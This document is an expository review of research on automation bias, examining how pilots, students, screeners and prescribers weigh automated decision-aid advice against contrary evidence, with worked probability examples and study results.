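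Only five students in the sample made a complete check. One of the five discounted the evidence, and the interval for that proportion runs from 0.5% to 72%, so we can't conclude that people who look at all the evidence hardly ever overrule it.

The researchers' broader claim is better supported. Ten of the 11 errors fell into the two categories they attribute to withdrawn attention, and the interval for that share runs from 59% to almost 100%. So withdrawn attention probably accounts for more than half of these errors, if the researchers classified them correctly. That is a big assumption, because a skipped reading is not always a sign of inattention.

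The intervals account for chance but not misclassification. If all four students who failed the recall test had seen the contradiction but misremembered it, there would be five cases of discounting and none of looking-but-not-seeing. I think this is unlikely for all four, given how little time they had, but it could easily be true of one.

The single case of discounting is doubtful too. This student knew what the readings showed, and he could have said so if he had overruled them because he trusted the aid. Perhaps he was too embarrassed to say it. He may also have taken in each reading but not put them together until the questionnaire asked him to, in which case he did not notice the conflict before he confirmed the diagnosis. Or he may have meant to reject the diagnosis and confirmed it by mistake. The number of students who knowingly sided with the aid could therefore be anywhere from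 none to five, not counting the six who skipped readings.

A larger experiment would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would be expensive. Each participant can provide at most one error, because only the first failure is a surprise and the questionnaire then reveals what the experiment is about. If discounting really accounts for 10% of errors, estimating this to within five percentage points would require about 140 errors. One student in eight made an error in the second experiment, so we would need about 1,100 students, each attending three sessions. The students in that experiment received €70 each, and at that rate the payments alone would come to about €77,000.

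No one seems to have published a repeat of the stop-and-ask procedure on this task, so the split still rests on a single experiment. A repeat could be smaller than that calculation suggests, because 43% of the aided students in the first experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. At that rate, about 330 students would produce 140 errors. Asking even the original 42 would have been useful, because 11 of them had opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid, more than twice as many as in the experiment with the questionnaire.

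## Weighing an aid's advice against contrary evidence

Only one student in the spacecraft task reported all the contradictory readings and still accepted the aid's diagnosis. That was an error, because the readings ruled the diagnosis out. When the readings are less conclusive, someone who notices a conflict and sides with a usually reliable aid may be making the better choice.

### What a contrary reading is worth

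If an aid is right nine times in ten, the odds are nine to one that its next piece of advice is right. A reading that contradicts the advice should lower those odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, the size of the drop depends on how much more likely the reading is when the aid is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose the aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 right and 100 wrong. A gauge contradicts 80 of the wrong ones (80%) and 36 of the right ones (4%), so a contradiction is 20 times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right. The aid is right in 36 of the 116 contradictions (31%), so a user who notices one should believe the gauge.

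A poorer gauge contradicts the same 80 wrong answers but also 144 of the right ones (16%), so it is only five times as likely to contradict the aid when the aid is wrong as when it is right. The aid is right in 144 of the 224 conflicts, or 64%, and the user should believe it. Because the initial odds are nine to one that the aid is right, a contrary reading justifies rejecting the advice only if that reading is more than nine times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

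If a gauge is always accurate, an aid that contradicts it is wrong, even if the aid has been right 999 times in a row. In the 1999 flight experiment, the researchers had declared the gauges always accurate, so following the aid against them couldn't be a reasonable gamble for someone who had read them.

The user may still have misread the gauge. If people misread it one time in 20, a reading that contradicts the aid is 19 times likelier when the aid is wrong than when it is right, so an aid that is right nine times in ten still has a 32% chance of being right in this case. If a second look shows the same thing, and errors in the two readings are independent, that chance falls to about 2%.

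Discounting means giving contrary evidence less weight than this calculation gives it. A user who treats the first gauge like the second will side with the aid when the aid and gauge conflict, even though the aid is wrong in about two-thirds of those conflicts. Milder discounting may do no harm. A user might think the first gauge is 10 times likelier to contradict the aid when the advice is wrong than when it is right, when the true figure is 20. That user would put the aid's chance of being right at 47% and still believe the gauge.

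A user can also weigh the gauge correctly but go wrong by overrating the aid. Someone who thinks the aid is right 99 times in 100 will still think it is 83% likely to be right after the first gauge contradicts it. This looks the same as discounting the gauge, so a researcher needs to know what the user believed about the aid, as well as what the user saw, to tell the two errors apart.

The right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the aid reports an engine fire and the first gauge contradicts it, leaving a 31% chance of a real fire. Shutting the engine down is still sensible if ignoring a real fire would be more than 2.2 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot can therefore give the gauge's reading its full weight and still follow the aid.

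### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Pilots in icing conditions have to weigh such uncertain evidence quickly. Ice can make the wing stall, meaning it loses much of its lift, or it can stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The recoveries are nearly opposite, so mistaking one stall for the other can make the situation much worse. A pilot normally lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps for a tailplane stall.

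Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for this problem with 27 pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a project overview that Sarter co-wrote, describes the experiment. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that pilots feel in real icing. The aids were right 70% of the time.

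Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information and 88.89% with inaccurate information. If pilots had ignored the aid when it was wrong, they should have stalled about as often as the unaided pilots. The unaided pilots avoided a stall 70% of the time using only the feel of the aircraft and their ordinary instruments, so that evidence was usable, and wrong advice somehow stopped pilots from using it.

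An aid that is right 70% of the time and produces these stall rates would lead to a stall on about 39% of approaches, so pilots would be better off without it. If the rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it. But pilots might rely more on a better aid and stall even more often when it failed.

If an aid is 70% reliable, the odds that its advice is right are only seven to three. A pilot can therefore justify overruling the advice if a contrary sensation in the controls is just over 2.3 times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A pilot who could tell the two kinds of shaking apart would probably have evidence that strong.

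Some pilots may not have known what the shaking meant, though. In the same project's survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking for ice, although they can't see the tailplane. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in their understanding of icing. In the experiment, inaccurate information was especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot who can't interpret a vibration has no reason to give it weight, so he may have no option but to follow the aid.

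We can't tell from the stall rates whether the other pilots discounted what they felt. Shaking controls are harder to skip than a gauge that stays hidden until someone clicks on it, so failure to check is a less likely explanation here. But a pilot absorbed in carrying out a command may hardly register the shaking, which is like looking without seeing. Another may notice the conflict but let the plane stall while working out which source to believe, without having sided with the aid.

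Inaccurate information did more harm with the command display than with the status display. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected. A pilot given a command can skip that step. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfect. Bragg and colleagues thought commands could be justified when a problem such as a stall leaves no time for diagnosis.

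### Telling pilots how sure the aid is

A pilot can learn little about a particular warning from an aid's overall reliability. Suppose half of an aid's advice is 95% likely to be right and the other half only 45%, which averages 70%. The pilot feels a vibration that is three times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If he knows only the average, he should estimate a 44% chance that the advice is right and overrule it. If he knows that the advice is from the more reliable half, he should raise that estimate to 86% and follow it. If he knows it is from the less reliable half, he should lower the estimate to 21%.

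McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots could use continually updated information about an aid's confidence in its own performance. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a display of its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

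Both groups had the aid, so the comparison doesn't show whether the confidence display made wrong advice harmless, or why pilots reversed their response. They may have paid more attention to how the aircraft was behaving, or they may have seen the confidence figure drop. In the second case, they were still relying on the aid, and might have persisted if the display had shown high confidence in wrong advice.

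### Two answers in a race

Stall rates show only how an approach ended. Psychologists can learn more from a task repeated thousands of times, because the pattern of fast and slow answers helps show how people chose. Evidence-accumulation models use this pattern by treating a choice between two answers as a race between two counters, one for each, that fill up as evidence comes in. The first counter to reach a set level, called the threshold, determines both the answer and the response time. A person can be more careful by raising the threshold, but will then take longer to answer.

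Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied such a model to air traffic control in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Their participants saw two aircraft heading for the same intersection and judged whether they would come within five nautical miles of each other. In the model, one counter stood for "conflict" and the other for "non-conflict". The aid's advice could speed up the counter for the answer it recommended (excitation) or slow down the other one (inhibition).

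Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 10 units and two aircraft really are in conflict. What the person sees adds 4 units a second to the "conflict" counter and 2 to the "non-conflict" counter. Without an aid, the "conflict" counter reaches the threshold first, after 2.5 seconds, and the person answers correctly.

Now the aid wrongly recommends "non-conflict". If it slows the "conflict" counter to 2.5 units a second, the correct answer still wins, but only after four seconds. Its lead is smaller, so the random variation in real decisions will make it lose more often. If the aid instead adds 3 units a second to the "non-conflict" counter, the wrong answer wins after two seconds.

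The difference between inhibition and excitation is clearer when the person takes in nothing about the aircraft. An aid that only slows a counter can't produce an answer, because neither counter is filling. An aid that adds 3 units a second to one counter produces an answer in 3.3 seconds. Strong excitation can therefore trigger a response by itself, whereas inhibition can only influence a judgement the person still has to make.

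### What the fitted models found

The 24 participants, most in their early twenties, each made 2,400 decisions over two days, with eight seconds for each decision. For half of the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. When its advice was correct, they were right on 94% of trials, compared with 89% on similar trials without the aid. When its advice was wrong, they were right on 73%, again compared with 89%. Their overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, slightly better than the person or the aid alone.

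Wrong advice also slowed people's correct answers, which took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds without the aid. Correct advice did not noticeably speed people up. Both results suggest inhibition, and the fitted model also showed much more inhibition than excitation, with hardly any change in the thresholds. Strickland and colleagues concluded that the advice was unlikely to trigger answers unless people also took in information about the aircraft.

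Whether people were wrong to be swayed depends on what each kind of error cost them. When someone who judges 89% of these pairs correctly disagrees with a 90% reliable aid, the aid has a 53% chance of being right. If all errors cost the same, it would hardly matter whether the person sided with the aid. But the researchers had set the bonus so that accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting good advice. Siding with the aid paid only if it was at least 83% likely to be right, and a participant who always obeyed it would have earned no bonus. Participants didn't know these figures, but they did know that accepting wrong advice would cost them substantially more than rejecting good advice.

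Going by the bonus, participants should usually have trusted their own judgement. When the advice was wrong, they gave the wrong answer on 27% of trials, 16 percentage points more than without the aid. Following the aid may have been sound on some of these trials, because participants may have had only a faint impression of where the aircraft were heading. Strickland and colleagues didn't set out to assess this, but they note that following an aid that performs better than its user can be the best policy, even though doing so is usually defined as "misuse" whenever the aid is wrong.

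The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), as would be expected if each person gave the aid about the same weight every time. Telling such people to trust the aid less would prevent some errors and cause others. To reduce both kinds of error, they would need a way to tell good advice from bad, as the pilots with the confidence display had.

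### More reliable aids

*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment by the same group, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time on the same kind of task. People trusted the 75% aid less, and its advice affected their choices and response times less. According to the fitted model, people used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, the advice itself added evidence to the counter for the recommended answer, so the aid came closer to triggering responses.

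Giving a more reliable aid more weight is reasonable. When a person who is right 89% of the time disagrees with an aid, the aid has about a 27% chance of being right if it is 75% reliable and about a 70% chance if it is 95% reliable, so the person should overrule the first aid and side with the second. A person could give the better aid a great deal of weight and still examine every pair of aircraft. But if the advice can trigger the answer, the person may see strong contrary evidence too late to use it, or may never look for it.

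*Automated decision aids* also reports that people who trusted the aid more accumulated more evidence directly from its advice. Trust may therefore lead people to treat the advice itself as evidence. The correlation doesn't prove this, because people who let the aid answer for them have fewer chances to notice its mistakes and may trust it more as a result.

### Weakened evidence or evidence never taken in

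Inhibition sounds much like discounting, since the contrary evidence is there but counts for less. The models can't establish that this happens in the mind, because the researchers fitted them to choices and response times, and the "conflict" counter can fill slowly for more than one reason. A participant may have seen that the aircraft were converging and given this too little weight, which would be discounting. Another may have read "non-conflict", looked less carefully at the distances, and so collected less evidence of a conflict, which would be a failure of attention.

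The results count against the simplest form of inattention, in which people follow the aid without looking at the aircraft. If they had never looked, they would have followed nearly all the wrong advice, but they answered correctly on 73% of those trials. Skipping the aircraft on only some trials, and judging the rest as well as they did without the aid, does not fully explain the results either. People would have had to skip about 18% of trials to lower their accuracy under wrong advice from the unaided 89% to 73%. Skipping that many would have raised their accuracy under correct advice only to 91%, below the actual 94%.

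The response times don't fit this explanation well either. Correct answers under wrong advice averaged 2.48 seconds, and if the explanation is right, people had looked on all of those trials. If looking took just as long under correct advice, the skipped trials would have needed to average about half a second to bring the overall average down to 2.08 seconds. Half a second is barely enough time to read a label and press a key. Strickland and colleagues also found no support for the idea that people took in the advice before processing the aircraft, which would have given one counter a head start.

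It is much harder to rule out that participants looked at the aircraft without paying full attention. Eye tracking would help to some extent, because researchers could fit the model only to trials on which participants had looked at both aircraft for as long as they usually did without an aid. If wrong advice still slowed the contrary counter, shorter looking times could not be the reason. To find out what participants had taken in, researchers would also have to stop some trials and ask where the aircraft were heading, much as in the spacecraft task.

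## Earlier failures, lost sleep and time pressure

People gave more weight to advice from a 95% reliable aid than from a 75% reliable one, so an aid's record affects how they use it. Their own condition and the time they have may matter too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, combines these influences in one model.

### A model with two feedback loops

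The model starts with a person's tendency to over-rely on a particular aid. The strength of this tendency depends on factors such as how reliable the aid has been and the person's attitude to technology. The tendency does not reduce checking by itself. Someone inclined to leave the diagnosis to the aid may still check it when they have nothing else to do.

Whether the tendency makes operators process information less attentively depends on their state and on how much other work needs their attention. An inattentive operator opens fewer readings, or opens them all but takes in less of what they show. This does no harm until the aid gives wrong advice or fails to report a problem.

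The outcome then affects the tendency itself through two feedback loops that Reichenbach and colleagues describe. In the positive, or self-reinforcing, loop, each piece of correct advice raises the user's trust, and the user eventually puts less effort into checking. When nothing goes wrong, the user is rewarded for saving effort and checks even less. Luedtke and Moebus had called a similar process "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and makes the user check more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success, partly because Lee and Moray had found in 1992 that a single failure can considerably reduce trust.

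The negative loop works only if the user finds out about the failure. On the simulated spacecraft, the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so the students learned about every wrong diagnosis they accepted. Many real errors are harder to notice. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 50 times and its errors are found only by checking. In 1,000 pieces of advice, a user who checks everything will find 20 errors, one who checks half will find about 10, and one who checks a tenth will find about two. If they all count unchecked advice as correct, the aid will seem more reliable to those who check less, with apparent error rates of 2%, 1% and 0.2%.

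The model as a whole is hard to refute. If an operator trusts an aid completely and still checks it carefully, a light workload or a good night's sleep can always explain why. The model also treats most automation bias as a problem of attention, so it does little to explain why some people notice the contrary evidence and discount it. The feedback loops are easier to test, because they predict how trust, checking and errors should change as an aid succeeds or fails.

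### One early failure

The experiment that stopped at the decision had 88 students in four groups of 22. The groups differed in whether the final wrong diagnosis came after five or 20 correct ones, and in whether the aid had also been wrong at the start. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each 30-minute block and at the end. The researchers hid this question among 17 others so that the students would not guess which one mattered.

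Manzey and colleagues tracked trust over time in the two groups that had 20 correct diagnoses. Among students who had not experienced an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, trust dropped after the early failure and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It then recovered slowly but never caught up with the first group's. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

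The researchers concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. That figure is approximate, because the students' last rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses. Still, one failure clearly counted for much more than one success.

Students who had experienced an early failure checked more than the others throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. Perhaps checking had become routine. They may also have seen no contradiction between trusting an aid and checking it, since an aid can deserve a high rating and still occasionally make a serious mistake.

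The students without an early failure are a better test of the positive loop, but they provide weak evidence for it. Their trust rose as the aid kept succeeding, but their checking did not decline significantly. Two hours may have been too short. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

A difference of about five percentage points in readings can mean a larger difference in complete checks. If a diagnosis requires three readings and a student skips 8% of readings at random, about 22% of the checks will be incomplete. If the student skips 2.6%, only about 8% will be. We might therefore expect the early failure to have prevented many errors, and overall it seems to have done so. Of the 44 students who had not met an earlier failure, nine (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Wrong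 diagnoses during training also made people check more in one of the 2008 experiments.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Most of the difference comes from the short sessions. In the long sessions, where the researchers had found the lasting gap in checking, the errors were three and two. The protection may have faded even though the checking continued, or the difference between short and long sessions may be chance. The overall result is not very secure either, because a gap of nine to two or larger would occur about one time in 20 if an early failure made no difference (Fisher's exact test).

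The positive loop also predicts more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. But among students without an earlier failure, there were three errors after 20 correct diagnoses and six after five. These numbers are too small to show that a long run of successes makes people safer, but they don't support the idea that it makes them more careless.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

People learn from an early failure that the aid can be wrong. The kind of failure also matters, even when it is a complete surprise. In the experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process. Two groups received perfect advice from an aid for several trials, and then the aid gave one group wrong advice and the other no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

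While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both undid some of these benefits, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate.

Both groups had come to depend on the same perfect aid, so under the model they would have about the same tendency to over-rely. If that experience had mainly left them out of practice or too inattentive to diagnose a fault, missing advice should also have hurt accuracy badly. It hurt accuracy only modestly, which suggests that most people could still work out what was wrong when they had to. Wrong advice probably did more damage because it gave them an answer, so they no longer needed to look for one.

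The students in the 1999 flight simulation also followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events, but they knew beforehand that both could happen. In this study, participants did not expect either kind of failure, which makes the comparison cleaner. The result may not apply to an aid that normally gives no signal when all is well. An operator who is already dealing with a fault will soon notice that the diagnosis is missing, but an engine monitor that misses a malfunction looks the same as one with nothing to report.

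### Awake for more than 20 hours

If people check poorly because they lack the capacity, they should check worse when they are tired. The Berlin group tested this with 32 engineering students, using the simulated spacecraft. Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students started with the night session.

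In each session, the students worked with an aid for three of the five 40-minute blocks. Half had the simplest of the three earlier aids, and half had the most automated. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before its first wrong one, in the fourth block of the second session.

The researchers were unsure what to expect. In earlier work with a similar task, operators who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information while monitoring the system, so tired students might rely on the aid more. But students who knew they were tired might be more careful to avoid mistakes.

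Students were more careful at night. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds over a diagnosis instead of 19.6. Seven of the 16 students who encountered the wrong diagnosis by day followed it (44%), compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night (6%).

Slowness could explain the extra three seconds, but not why the students opened more readings. Their care also had drawbacks. At night they rated their effort and workload higher, and they responded more slowly to the connection symbol, one of their two secondary tasks. Those responses slowed further as the session went on, even in the blocks with the aid.

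The researchers explained this with Hockey's compensatory control model, in which tired people protect their most important task by working harder and by letting their performance on less important ones decline. They also suggested that sleep loss may make people less willing to take risks, and that checking may have helped the students stay awake. If checking did help them stay awake, tired operators might check more only when they have little else to do.

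The result counts against the idea that poor checking comes only from scarce capacity. The students' slower responses suggest that lost sleep reduced their capacity, but they used more of what they had for checking. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day are unlikely to have lacked the capacity to check it, since others managed to check at five in the morning.

However, the students were only mildly impaired on the simplest measure. In a short reaction test before the session, they took 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, a difference of about 5%. On a sleepiness scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.67 at night and 2.44 by day. Someone nodding off at the controls will probably not check anything. The students also knew that they were taking part in an unusual night session, and may have made an effort that a worker on his twentieth night shift would not.

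The order of the sessions could also explain part of the difference in errors, if people learn a task better when they are rested. Every student met the wrong diagnosis in the second session, so those who met it at night had first used the aid by day, and those who met it by day had first used it at night. The difference in checking does not have this problem, because the researchers compared each student's checking by day and at night, and half the students did the sessions in each order.

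In the daytime, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 75.5% of the necessary readings on average, while those who rejected it opened 94.9%. The students who followed it also checked less and less over time. It looks as if the positive loop occurred in some people but not in others, a difference that an average over everyone would hide. But some of the decline may reflect the lapse that led to the error, because the analysis included the wrong diagnosis itself. For that diagnosis, the students who accepted it opened only 61.5% of the readings, and the others opened all of them.

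After 36 correct diagnoses, the rested students were about as likely to accept a wrong one as the 42 aided students in an earlier experiment, who had seen only 18 correct ones (error rates of 44% and 43%). The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but here too a longer run of successes did not lead to more errors.

### Half the time to look

A tired operator can compensate by trying harder, but one with only a few seconds has less opportunity to do so. We would therefore expect people in a hurry to rely more on the aid.

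Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, tested the effect of time pressure in simulated luggage screening. Participants inspected X-ray images either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Everyone had 9 seconds per image on some trials and 4.5 on others. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and in the other it gave advice afterwards, before their final decision.

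When the advice came first, time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid. If people had just adopted the aid's answer, having less time would have made no difference, so they must have relied at least partly on their own hurried inspection. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced performance only for people without an aid, possibly because people who had not finished looking could still use the aid's answer. People who get the advice first also have to read it in the same few seconds they have to inspect the image, if they read it at all.

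Neither experiment found any benefit from time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In a yes-or-no task scored by the number of correct decisions, this can happen only if people reject more right advice than wrong advice. Rejecting a small share of the right advice can be enough. Suppose an aid is right about 950 bags out of 1,000. A screener who rejects 60% of the wrong advice corrects 30 errors, but if the same screener also rejects 6% of the right advice, that adds 57 errors, and the number of correct decisions falls to 923. To match the aid's score, the screener would have to reject wrong advice at 19 times the rate of right advice.

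This screener catches more than half of the aid's errors, so by the usual measure he shows less automation bias than a colleague who accepts everything, but the colleague gets 27 more bags right. Counting only commission errors would favour the first screener, and that might still be right if the errors he catches are missed bombs and the ones he adds are needless searches.

Some other experiments found that people in a hurry follow the aid more, and that this can help. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searching for targets in a simulated drone task were more likely to depend on the aid when they were under time pressure. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar 2009 result by Rice and Keller. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly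 reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, but under time pressure they followed it and did at least as well as it would have done alone.

It is unclear why time pressure helped in these experiments but not in the luggage screening. People may rely on an aid only when they feel they have not seen enough to judge for themselves, and 4.5 seconds of looking at an X-ray may be enough to form an opinion, even a poor one.

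Accuracy alone does not show how much people looked at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), people uncovered each image with the mouse, and the computer recorded how much they had exposed before deciding. Some had 5 seconds per image and others 10. When there was no target, the people with less time uncovered less of the image. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, by Rieger and Manzey, reports later experiments with a simulated medical search. People searched less under time pressure and also when they had an aid. Again, they did worse with the aid than the aid would have done alone.

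People in a hurry have little choice but to uncover less of an image. The reduced search with an aid is more interesting, because an aid does not shorten the time available. It seems that people stopped looking sooner because they had an answer, and so lost some of the benefit of their own search, but they did not follow that answer consistently enough to match the aid's accuracy.

People can also choose to hurry. On the spacecraft task, an operator who confirms a diagnosis quickly gets the repair started sooner. In an earlier version of the task, which Lorenz and colleagues used in 2002, one group lacked this incentive because their aid carried out the repair by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, these operators spent more time checking than those with a less automated aid, although strong practice effects make the result hard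 to interpret. They may have used the wait to check because they had nothing to gain from a quick answer.

### Busy, hurried and tired

A simple capacity account predicts that people will check less when they are busier, more hurried or more tired. The gauge experiments support this for busy people, but only when the routine's reliability was constant. The search experiments support it for hurried people, who looked less, though whether they also follow the aid more depends on the task. The prediction failed for tired people, since the students checked more after a night without sleep.

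Capacity also cannot explain why one early failure led the students to check more for the rest of the session, because the failure gave them a reason to check without increasing the attention they had available. In the night sessions, participants left the connection symbol until later because they thought the diagnosis mattered more, which suggests that people partly choose which task to neglect.

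That choice may disappear when every task is important and there is no spare time. The Berlin researchers tested tired people on a fairly undemanding task, and the luggage experiments did not involve sleep loss. Nobody in these experiments was both exhausted and overloaded, as a doctor prescribing at the end of a night shift may be. An experiment could keep people awake and then vary how many tasks they had to do at once. If tired participants stopped checking when their workload increased, the capacity account would be right about the conditions in which checking is hardest.

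## Medical prescribing with faulty alerts

Many doctors prescribe through software that displays an alert when it finds a problem with an order, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The software can miss a real problem or warn about a safe medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how these faults affect prescribers. Participants had no time limit and no other task to do at the same time.

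### Nine patients and a drug reference

The 120 participants were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. For each patient, they saw a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient because, for example, the dose was harmful or the drug interacted badly with another on the list. They had to leave out any medicine they believed to be an error and prescribe the rest. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

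Three of the patients had no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, the software correctly warned about only the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one.

A student who received an alert could remove the medicine or override the alert by entering a reason. The alert linked to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference that students could open at any time. The raw data in this task were the handbook pages and the patient's history. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check and to believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert. A student who had read and understood the right page therefore had no good reason to follow a false alert.

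In fact, the software was wrong in half the scenarios where it was switched on. Students could have discovered this by looking things up, but those who didn't would have had little reason to doubt what they had been told.

The researchers also varied how much the students had to deal with. Six scenarios listed three medicines each, and three scenarios listed eight, along with more symptoms, test results and other details. In three of the shorter scenarios, a task appeared while the student was viewing drug information. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing.

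### Errors with and without alerts

Prescribing the dangerous medicine counted as an omission error, and withholding the safe one as a commission error.

| Scenario | Omission: no alerts | Omission: correct alerts | Omission: faulty alerts | Commission: no alerts | Commission: correct alerts | Commission: faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
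| Three medicines, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With faulty alerts, students made more omission errors than commission errors, the reverse of the 1999 flight experiment. But they also missed about half of the dangerous medicines when they had no alerts, so the faulty alerts account for only part of the 78% omission error rate. The faulty alerts raised omission errors by 29 percentage points and commission errors by 57, so by this measure false alerts did more harm than missing ones.

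The students overrode about 8% of the correct alerts and prescribed the medicines anyway, giving reasons such as the patient's usual dose. They overrode false alerts about four times as often, which suggests that many could tell false alerts from correct ones.

If both kinds of error count equally, the software would have to be right in about two-thirds of scenarios to do more good than harm, because correct alerts prevented 0.43 errors per scenario and faulty ones added 0.86. If only dangerous prescriptions count, it would have to be right in about 41% of scenarios. Both figures assume that students would behave the same way with more reliable software, but students might well check it less.

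Interruptions made no significant difference. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could easily resume them. The researchers also had to exclude students who never triggered the interruption, which removed 36 of the 120 without alerts but only four of those with faulty alerts. The remaining students in the two conditions were therefore not quite comparable.

### What the students looked up

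The system recorded which handbook pages each student opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed these logs for the six scenarios without interruptions. Each row of the table combines the three-medicine and eight-medicine scenarios.

| Medicine and condition | Opened its page | Erred after opening it | Erred without opening it |
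|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, no alerts | 113 of 240 | 40 of 113 (35%) | 73 of 127 (57%) |
| Dangerous, correct alert | 106 of 240 | 8 of 106 (8%) | 12 of 134 (9%) |
| Dangerous, alert missing | 37 of 240 | 17 of 37 (46%) | 168 of 203 (83%) |
| Safe, false alert | 111 of 227 | 51 of 111 (46%) | 96 of 116 (83%) |

(The matching percentages in the last two rows are a coincidence.)

The last row covers only 227 cases because an alert appeared only after the student entered the medicine, and in the other 13 cases the student apparently never did. The 2017 analysis counted those 13 as commission errors, although no alert can have caused them. Removing them lowers the rate only from 67% to 65%.

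Eleven of the 120 students never opened the handbook, despite being told to double-check. The others still checked when they had alerts, but they checked different things. When the software warned them about a medicine, they opened its page about half the time, whether or not the warning was right. When the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine, they opened its page in only 15% of cases, compared with 47% when they worked without alerts. Many students seem to have treated a missing alert as a sign that the medicine was safe.

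Some of that drop may have other causes. The researchers had advised students to use the handbook when the alerts were off. Every scenario with a missing alert also contained a false one, which may have distracted students from the dangerous medicine. A student who had just dealt with one warning may also have felt that the safety check was done. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the two faults because both appeared in the same scenarios.

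The unopened pages explain only part of the rise in omission errors. If students had opened the page in 15% of cases but otherwise erred at the same rates as without alerts, they would have missed the dangerous medicine in 54% of cases, but they actually missed it in 77%.

Students could also catch an error without opening the page, by comparing what they remembered about the drug with the patient's history. They did so in 54 cases without alerts but in only 35 with faulty ones, even though they left the page closed far more often when alerts were faulty. The software evidently made them less likely to use what they already knew, which is also a kind of incomplete cross-checking but can't be detected from clicks.

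### Errors after opening the right page

The students made most of these errors without opening the relevant page. They had opened the page for the dangerous medicine before only 17 of the 185 omission errors with faulty alerts (9%). They had opened the page that showed the alert was wrong before 51 of the 147 commission errors that followed a false alert (35%).

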